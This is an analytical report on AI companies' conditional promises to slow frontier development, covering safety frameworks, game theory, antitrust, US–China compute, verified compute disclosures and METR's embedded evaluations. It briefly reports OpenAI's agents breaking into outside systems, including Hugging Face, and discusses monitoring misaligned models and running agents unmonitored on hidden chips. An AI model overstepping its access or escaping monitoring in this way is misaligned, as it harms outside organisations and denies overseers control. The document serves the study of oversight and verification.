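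The clause OpenAI added to its safety framework in April 2025 is more a permission than a promise, because it lets OpenAI weaken its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

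The reasoning behind OpenAI's exception is sensible. If 90 out of 100 would-be attackers can already get what they want from an unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model stop at most the other ten. OpenAI also stated the exception in advance, so anyone relying on the framework knows how it might weaken. But the least careful developer can then lower the standard for every company with a similar exception.

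Anthropic's commitments about competitors are more elaborate. They date from February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what others did. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated research. Anthropic describes three situations.

| Situation | Exact condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
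| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

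The two duties to delay leave a large gap. If Anthropic has a close, careless rival, it is neither safely ahead nor facing only careful competitors, so it need not delay. That is the dangerous race that people most want such promises to prevent. The word "all" widens the gap, because even if only one of ten competitors is reckless, Anthropic is as free not to delay as if all ten were.

The standard of proof also works in the company's favour, because it has no duty without clear or strong evidence. With Claude Opus 4, uncertainty had the opposite effect: Anthropic applied stronger safeguards because it could not tell whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In November 2026 it judged that it had met its threshold for automated research, but OpenAI was one point behind on the index described earlier, so Anthropic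 could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would soon reach it.

### When a conditional promise holds

Game theory can show how much certainty such promises need. Suppose companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. The made-up numbers in the table combine profit and safety, with A's result first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

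Both companies do best when both slow, but a company that slows alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will slow. Slowing gives A an average of 8p, and racing gives it 6p + 4(1 − p). So A should slow only if

8p > 6p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

If each company is only 60% sure the other will slow down, both will race, though both would rather slow down together. A promise to slow down if the other does can prevent this, provided each can see what the other is doing and respond quickly. Neither can then race alone for long, so the choice is between slowing together, with a payoff of 8, and racing together, with a payoff of 4.

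Unclear evidence can end a mutual slowdown. Suppose developer A is 80% sure that developer B is slowing, and then hears a rumour that B is secretly training a model. In any given month, A has a 20% chance of hearing such a rumour if B is honest and an 80% chance if B is cheating. The rumour therefore lowers the odds that B is honest from 4:1 to 1:1. A is now only 50% sure, so it resumes, and B, which may have kept its word, sees this and resumes too. If the first month had passed without a rumour, the odds would have risen to 16:1, and the same rumour a month later would have left A 80% sure and still willing to wait. A mutual slowdown is therefore most fragile at the start, which is a reason to set up good monitoring before it begins.

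The table assumes that each company would rather slow together than win the race alone. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 10, not 6. In any single month, a company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust no longer helps and only fast detection can. Over 12 months, a company that keeps its promise gets 12 × 8 = 96. If it cheats from the start and the other company notices after three months, it gets 3 × 10 + 9 × 4 = 66. If the other company takes nine months to notice, the cheater gets 102, more than it would by keeping the promise. Detection must be faster in a shorter race. Over four months, a company gets 32 by keeping its promise and 34 by cheating for three months before the other notices.

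A company can also slow down before its rival does. Suppose the payoffs in the original table are monthly, and A pauses for the first two months of a year while B races. If B then joins in, A gets nothing for two months and 8 for each of the other ten, or 80 in total. If B refuses and A resumes, A gets 40. Racing all year would bring 48, so the pause is worthwhile if B has more than a 20% chance of following. Being able to resume makes the pause much more attractive. If A had vowed to stay paused whatever B did, it would get nothing all year if B refused, so it would need a chance above 60%.

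That figure is a little optimistic, because A returns to the race two months behind. If this lag reduces A's payoff from 4 to 3 a month, B's chance of following has to be above 36%.

### Alexander against Irving

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* started the main public argument about slowing down before rivals do. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SURA holds that companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, their worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others won't. Alexander adds that SURA's supporters have no plan for what to do if the race continues.

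Alexander divides the options into Plan A, which is to work for a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he places much of his hope in making Plan C go well. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a critical essay on Vitalik Buterin's blog, describes how Alexander wants Plan C to work. Safety-minded companies would build up the longest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together, use the lead to make one model safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. On this view, a company that stops today wastes time that would be far more useful later.

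Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander's argument on economic grounds. It is expensive to monitor models closely during training and to delay when something looks risky, and a company can afford to do so only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also believes there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, which makes stopping now look especially wasteful. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

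Safety-minded companies that try to save up a lead also race against each other to get it. All of them then reach the dangerous period sooner, perhaps with no more of a lead than before. Plan C also needs them to trust each other enough to pause together at the last moment, when they have the most to lose by pausing and have spent years trying to beat one another. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this plan is much the same as open jingoism about winning the AI race, because in both, people who are sure of their own goodness accelerate to stay ahead of everyone else. It tests the plan by asking what would happen if everyone acted this way, and the result is that every developer that considered itself the responsible one would race.

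Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause, and that Alexander admits this far into his post. The pause Irving defends is limited and ends if other companies do not follow. The pausing company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is less disruptive than using a definition that suits everyone. It says it would like to work with other companies and countries to improve the definition. It moves staff to other work, so it keeps them and can still earn money.

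Promising to resume addresses Alexander's complaint that there is no plan for a continuing race. The payoff example suggests that a company making this promise risks a few months of its lead, whereas one that has vowed never to restart risks all of it. A developer whose lead is already very short could still lose all of it in those few months.

Irving argues that it isn't necessarily easier to persuade companies to promise "we will pause if you do" than to persuade them to pause. Many people assume it is, because the promise requires nothing of a company until a rival moves. But to keep the promise, the company has to take an expensive step based on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions and how they will react to its own, which companies don't usually do. Anthropic's commitments seem to support Irving's argument, since they require strong evidence about every relevant competitor,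 and Anthropic concedes that such evidence will often be missing.

Under Irving's pause, the company still has to decide whether the others have followed, and that remains ambiguous. But once it has actually stopped, its rivals have something definite to respond to, and employees and governments can ask them why they haven't stopped too. If two companies each promise only to slow if the other does, both can wait forever for proof. The company could also make its later decision easier by specifying beforehand what evidence it will accept. It might say: "We stopped all frontier training on 1 March. We will resume on 1 June unless two of our three largest competitors have published an auditor's confirmation that they have stopped." Without a date and a test, a nervous board could find a reason to restart within weeks.

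Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they look. He accepts Alexander's point that a global pause may fail and that the world should prepare for that. He is unsure whether a moderate push for unilateral stopping would help or harm Plan C, but expects it would help on balance. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, since nobody has yet tried Irving's pause or knows how rivals would respond to it.

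### What the leaders supported and what they promised

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later reached 1,171. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

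The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to use them. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further, writing beside his signature that he would also like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

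*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the heads of the companies made public statements about pacing on 12 September. At 10 a.m. Amodei published his first essay on pacing. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed xAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

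Berkowitz's conclusion that the industry's moguls had "vowed to limit themselves" overstates what happened. Only one of the four made a new commitment in response, and it did not limit the speed of anything. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic immediately committed to one of them, giving embedded evaluators continuing access. The other two, limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, depended on other people.

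| Leader | What he supported in September | What he bound his company to | What the company had done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress, coordinated within democracies and then globally | Embedded evaluators | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks and began a 14-day waiting period |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier | Nothing about pace, though he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do | Cancelled a release in late September over safety concerns |
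| Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei's argument | Nothing | No comparable restriction is apparent |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing | No comparable restriction is apparent |

Even the steps in the last column were not part of a bargain. OpenAI had urgent reasons of its own to hold back. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems over the summer and that the company notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. Anthropic slowed first, as Irving recommends, but it did not say that it would restart unless others followed, so its rivals had no particular reason to respond. By early December the four companies had announced no mutual limit on how fast they develop AI.

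On the evening of the endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their support was a bid for regulatory capture (rules written to suit the companies they govern) or an election stunt. Sacks opposes a slowdown, but the challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity. Anthropic had partly met it by December, though its 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

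### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If car makers agreed to sell fewer cars, buyers would pay more. AI companies that agreed to delay better models would also restrict what customers can buy, even if their motive was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

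Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

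The endorsements look like weak evidence of an agreement, and they are weak commitments, because they contained no rate, date or duty. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear whether the leaders even agreed on what "slow" meant. Making such promises specific enough to be more useful would also make them legally riskier. "We will cap our research compute at 20% if you do the same" is easy to check, but a lawyer could easily read it as an invitation to collude.

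The law generally lets a company decide on its own to reduce its output, so Irving's pause is legally safer than a negotiated one. But a company would need careful legal advice before publicly offering to stay paused only if named rivals join in. A government can also remove the need for a private agreement by imposing the same limit on every developer, as Amodei's legislative proposals would.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would be hard to confine to safety, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could easily end up discussing prices as well. Guidance could specify what companies may share, such as test results and security methods. It would probably help less with a joint limit on research,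 which restrains competition much more directly. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement on speed, but it does little to excuse a company that has taken no steps of its own.

### Whether China makes slowing down pointless

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In September Amodei wrote that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed down "will pull ahead", which he considers a significant danger to national security. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so his rule allows only a modest slowdown.

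Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the American advantage should be measured in chips rather than months of research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, whereas a research lead of a few months can vanish overnight if someone steals a model or copies a method. Slowing down would also give American companies time to improve their security, without which their lead is not worth much. It might not even delay them overall, if a steadier pace prevents accidents like those that set OpenAI back by weeks or months in 2026.

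Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speedup is smaller than 3.5 because researchers cannot run everything in parallel. It is close to the square root of 3.5, the relationship Gan assumed in the model of compute caps. The American company could therefore match its counterpart's pace with about 29% of its usual research compute. With 57%, it would have twice the other company's research compute and still extend its lead, while using the rest for safety, security or customers.

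These figures allow a rough test of the compute cap that Larsen and Dean proposed, which would cut capability research from 64% of a company's chips to 15%. The American company would keep 23% of its research compute, which is 0.82 times what its Chinese counterpart has if both started with the same share of chips on research. Its research would run about 9% slower than the Chinese company's, and its lead would shrink by roughly a month a year. By this estimate, it could probably keep even a strict cap for a while without losing its lead.

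The United States could also run far more AI models. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each matched China's research separately, the country would still have 15 times as much left. Parrack argues that this would provide several AI defenders for every attacker, even with models no better than China's.

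But American companies already have this enormous advantage in chips and are still only months ahead. Followers can copy published ideas and distil the leaders' models, which takes far fewer resources than discovering everything themselves. Parrack replies that compute speeds up research more as AI does more of the work. That may be right, but a company gets the full benefit only by letting AI models do a great deal of its research, which pacing is meant to restrain. The chip advantage may work best as a reserve that lets the United States speed up again if China gets close.

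The estimate also depends on how each country divides its chips. China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept competing. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally and the Chinese project had one unit, each company would have 2.25 times the project's compute, and by the square-root rule its research would be only 1.5 times as fast. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed and China obtained many more advanced chips.

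Parrack's argument makes a slowdown of a year or so look less dangerous than Amodei suggests, but it does not show that the United States could slow down alone for many years. Lifland, who thinks making AI safe will take that long, favors having the United States pause first and seek an agreement with China. Irving favors much the same approach for a company and its rivals.

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue by Alexander, points out that under such an agreement both countries could keep running their existing models while they slowed the training of new ones. The dialogue's supporter of a pause says it is worth debating whether China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat in secret. With the payoffs used earlier, each country would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other was keeping its word.

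## What outsiders can verify

A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do needs evidence that they are slowing down, and their own word is weak evidence. Employees, customers and governments that rely on a developer's promise have the same problem. How much outsiders can verify depends mainly on whether the promise limits what the developer does in public or inside the company. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but checking which model wrote a company's research code requires access to its records.

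### From public releases to private research

The table starts with the promises that outsiders can check most easily and ends with those that they can hardly check at all.

| Promise | What someone would have to observe | Who can observe it today | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report or framework | The document and its date | Anyone | Publish late or thinly, or classify the model as exempt |
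| Release hold | Whether the model is on sale, and whether it has met the condition for release | Anyone can see a release; the company and its testers see the condition | Never mention the model, or judge the condition leniently |
| Staged release | Who has access, and what the checks between stages found | Users see the stages; the company sees most of the results | Call a wide release a test, or rush the checks |
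| Pause at a capability threshold | What the model can really do, and whether work stopped | The company, and evaluators it lets in | Test weakly, read unclear results generously, or amend the threshold |
| Training delay, or a ceiling on one run | When each large run starts and how big it is | The company, and partly the cloud provider if it rents its chips | Split the run, call it an experiment, or train elsewhere |
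| Waiting period | Which model does each piece of internal research | Staff, and evaluators who can read the records | Run the new model on unrecorded chips, or bring in research done with it outside |
| Compute cap | Every chip the company uses, and what each one is doing | The company, which may publish its own figures | Label capability research as something else, or leave chips out of the count |
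| Promise that depends on rivals | All of the above, at every relevant rival | Nobody | Exaggerate the doubts about rivals |

The promises that are easiest to check slow research the least. Waiting periods and compute caps restrict research directly, but a company could break either for months without outsiders noticing.

When a developer rents its chips, at least one outsider, the cloud provider, can observe some of its activity. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers largely already hold non-confidential data that could reveal how much compute a job uses and whether it is training a model or running one. A provider could therefore notice a huge training run that started during a promised delay. A developer might try to hide the run by splitting it up or altering it, a tactic known as compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*,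 Seferis and Fist develop a way to detect this from what providers can realistically see. But this data would not show whether an experiment served safety or capability, and a provider may not want to report one of its largest customers.

### What companies' own publications prove

Outsiders can read what a company publishes about its promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this systematically for 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Seven of the companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments include testing, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. None of them limits the pace of development, but the results show how much outsiders can learn from documents alone.

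The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. That made 480 judgements across the 16 companies. They used only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole group settled the rest.

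| Company | Questions answered yes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Nine others, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Apple had less than six months between signing and scoring, but the September 2023 signatories had over 15 months and still averaged well below the July group.

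Scores differed even more by topic. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and pictures, though many earned the points only because they made no models that generate either. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

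A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. They also have good reason to withhold some of it, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. As an invented example, suppose half of all companies guard their weights well, 70% of those publish nothing about it, and the companies that guard them badly all publish nothing. A company's silence then lowers the chance that it guards its weights well only from 50% to 41%.

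A point is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also undermining them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. OpenAI got the top score despite failing to give its Superalignment team the promised compute, because that promise was not among the White House commitments.

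The study recommends that companies say what evidence would show they had kept a promise, and then publish that evidence, for instance in a report six months later. This would work well for promises about publishing and testing. A company that promised to cap its research compute could also publish a figure every six months, but readers could not tell whether it was true.

### How verified compute disclosures work

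In a verified compute disclosure, a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean describe four steps.

1. The company logs every workload. Each entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip and who ran the job. For research, it includes the code and data, along with any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For running a finished model, it includes which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the company later trains on the output.
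2. The company classifies the workloads. It first converts hours on different chips into a common unit, so that an hour on a chip three times as powerful counts as three. AI models and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error rate and lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capability research. A project that uses more compute is more likely to be in the sample.
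4. An independent auditor checks the report.

Sampling projects makes mislabelling risky for the company. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute is really capability research, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% for one report but 97% over six reports, or three months. These figures assume that the descriptions are detailed enough for a reader to recognise capability research. They also assume that the descriptions are honest, but a company that lied about a project's category could lie about its purpose too.

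Larsen and Dean would move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel where false reports carry legal penalties. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves, to be sure they were not signing a lie. Larsen and Dean also argue that later regulation would be quicker to write if companies had already tried out the process.

### Forbidden work on unwatched chips

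These disclosures help enforce a compute cap. Lifland argues that nearly every other promise to slow down needs them too, because a company can evade almost any restriction by misleading auditors about how it uses its known chips or by doing the forbidden work on hidden ones. Auditors therefore have to confirm both that the known chips are doing what the company claims and that there are no others.

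Although a waiting period restricts the use of a model rather than a quantity of compute, an auditor cannot verify it just by asking researchers which model they are using. The auditor has to confirm that no internal job anywhere runs the new model, and has to separate internal jobs from customers' jobs, since the company may still sell the model. Someone also has to check that no customer is using it for AI research and passing the results back. These checks do not work if the company has a data centre that the auditor does not know about.

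Promises about safeguards have the same weakness. A company might promise to monitor all of its AI agents, then run some unmonitored on hidden chips.

A small amount of hidden compute can greatly increase a company's capability research. Under the proposed 15% cap, a company that declares 100 units of compute would be allowed to spend 15 of them on this research. If it secretly rents another 10 units and uses them all for research, its total compute rises by only 10%, but its research compute rises by two thirds, from 15 units to 25.

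Release holds do not need the disclosures at all. Lifland's argument is weaker for promises about a single enormous training run, which would be hard to hide because it uses so many chips. Lifland replies that delaying such runs without slowing the research between them leaves the software overhang described earlier, and that slowing the research requires the disclosures.

### What a 6% error would mean

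Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. Their summary does not specify what the 6% is a percentage of, and the answer makes a large difference.

If the 6% means percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than it declared. Under the square-root relationship that Gan assumed, its research would run about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. If the 6% means a percentage of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%, and research would be only about 3% faster.

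On either reading, an auditor could easily distinguish a company keeping to 15% from one still using 64%. Stricter limits would be harder to enforce. Lifland and colleagues would allow at most 5% for capability research, and an error of six points could more than double that share.

The estimate also leaves several problems unsolved. Larsen and Dean worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capability research, both of which can happen without anyone lying outright. For example, a team may sincerely believe its project is safety research. Larsen and Dean propose that each company state explicitly that it is engaging in neither practice, so that exploiting the ambiguity would require a false statement. Executives could still deceive the auditor, or employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge.

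Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can check. Some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no transcripts of their work, so an auditor has to judge whether that work was genuine customer business without reading it.

### Verification at the chips

The disclosures begin with logs that the company writes itself. Equipment attached to the chips could provide evidence that does not depend on those logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record the traffic between chips. Simple, highly secure hardware commits the company to that record so that it cannot be altered later. Inspectors then evaluate the evidence on computers cut off from any network, and can rerun some of the work to see whether it gives the same result.

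The two sides would not have to trust each other's chips, which matters most for an agreement between rival countries. A single company could use the same equipment to convince its competitors without showing them its methods.

Parts of a verification system are close to ready, but nobody can yet rely on a complete one. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things that can be verified now or in the near future, including the amount of compute and how a developer allocates it. The network design includes cryptographic proofs, which would let inspectors confirm a computation without seeing it, only as a backup for use if the technique matures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a trial by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of AI chips in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment,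 controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

False alarms may be as dangerous as missed violations. In the earlier example of two companies slowing together, one misleading rumour restarted the race, and a faulty sensor could do the same. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for tests that identify the usual causes of false alarms before anyone relies on the system. Both sides would also agree in advance on an investigation that reveals progressively more information until it establishes whether the cause was a technical fault or bad faith.

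### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside a company with almost as much access as an employee. They can examine things that chip records don't show, such as whether staff take a safety test seriously. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit a team of them. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing.

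Anthropic soon began to carry out this step. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It adds that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides whether information falls into those categories.

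Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Governments force banks to admit these examiners, as Karpf pointed out, whereas METR has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and independence rules out owning shares in the company. METR is funded by donations, though it accepts free use of companies' models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that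 it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies and that this influenced the project's design. For example, METR let participating companies withdraw without anyone announcing it, so the absence of a finding about a company does not show that it has a clean record.

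Gyges is right about authority. The complaint about independence is harder to assess, because independence depends mostly on whether METR contradicts the company when it has reason to, and METR did so several times in 2026.

Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reviewers need relevant expertise and consistent methods as well as access. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss what it can do with better software around it.

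### What METR found in 2026

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small, coarse staff survey, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR based its agreement on other evidence that had appeared since the report, and would probably have disagreed without it.

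In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned models using Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion is much less reassuring for stronger models. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

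METR arranged this review before it had employee-like access. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report, so they could check whether its argument was coherent but not whether Anthropic had left out an inconvenient fact.

METR's November assessment of research acceleration drew on much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, and its evaluators spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic from 12 August, together doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

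The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of a composite index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result varied considerably with the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 understates it.

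METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The access mattered because Anthropic had described the acceleration differently in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out an important uncertainty,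 since two was the company's threshold. The public learned of this uncertainty because an outsider had read both versions.

### How redactions limit what readers can check

Anthropic told METR that its extensive redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a better training method would speed up the race that pacing is meant to slow. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything about its research.

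METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was removed. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different estimate.

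The formal terms were a poor guide to how much the public got to see. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November METR had far better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Evaluators who see more confidential information will usually have more that they cannot publish. If two unconnected evaluators studied the same unredacted evidence, readers could at least see whether they agreed.

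None of these reviews tested a promise to slow down, and Anthropic announced its 14-day wait only after METR had published them. An embedded evaluator could check that wait if Anthropic gave it access to the relevant records. In each review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but criticised how the company had supported or described its case. This criticism is useful evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that Anthropic should stop.

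### Whether staff can talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how uncertain that help can be.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR published its report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

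The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

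OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies, and that it needed a high degree of trust to do its work. It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who hands over secrets carelessly, even to a trustworthy evaluator. It could also use a broad confidentiality rule to remove people who tell evaluators more than it wants them to. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

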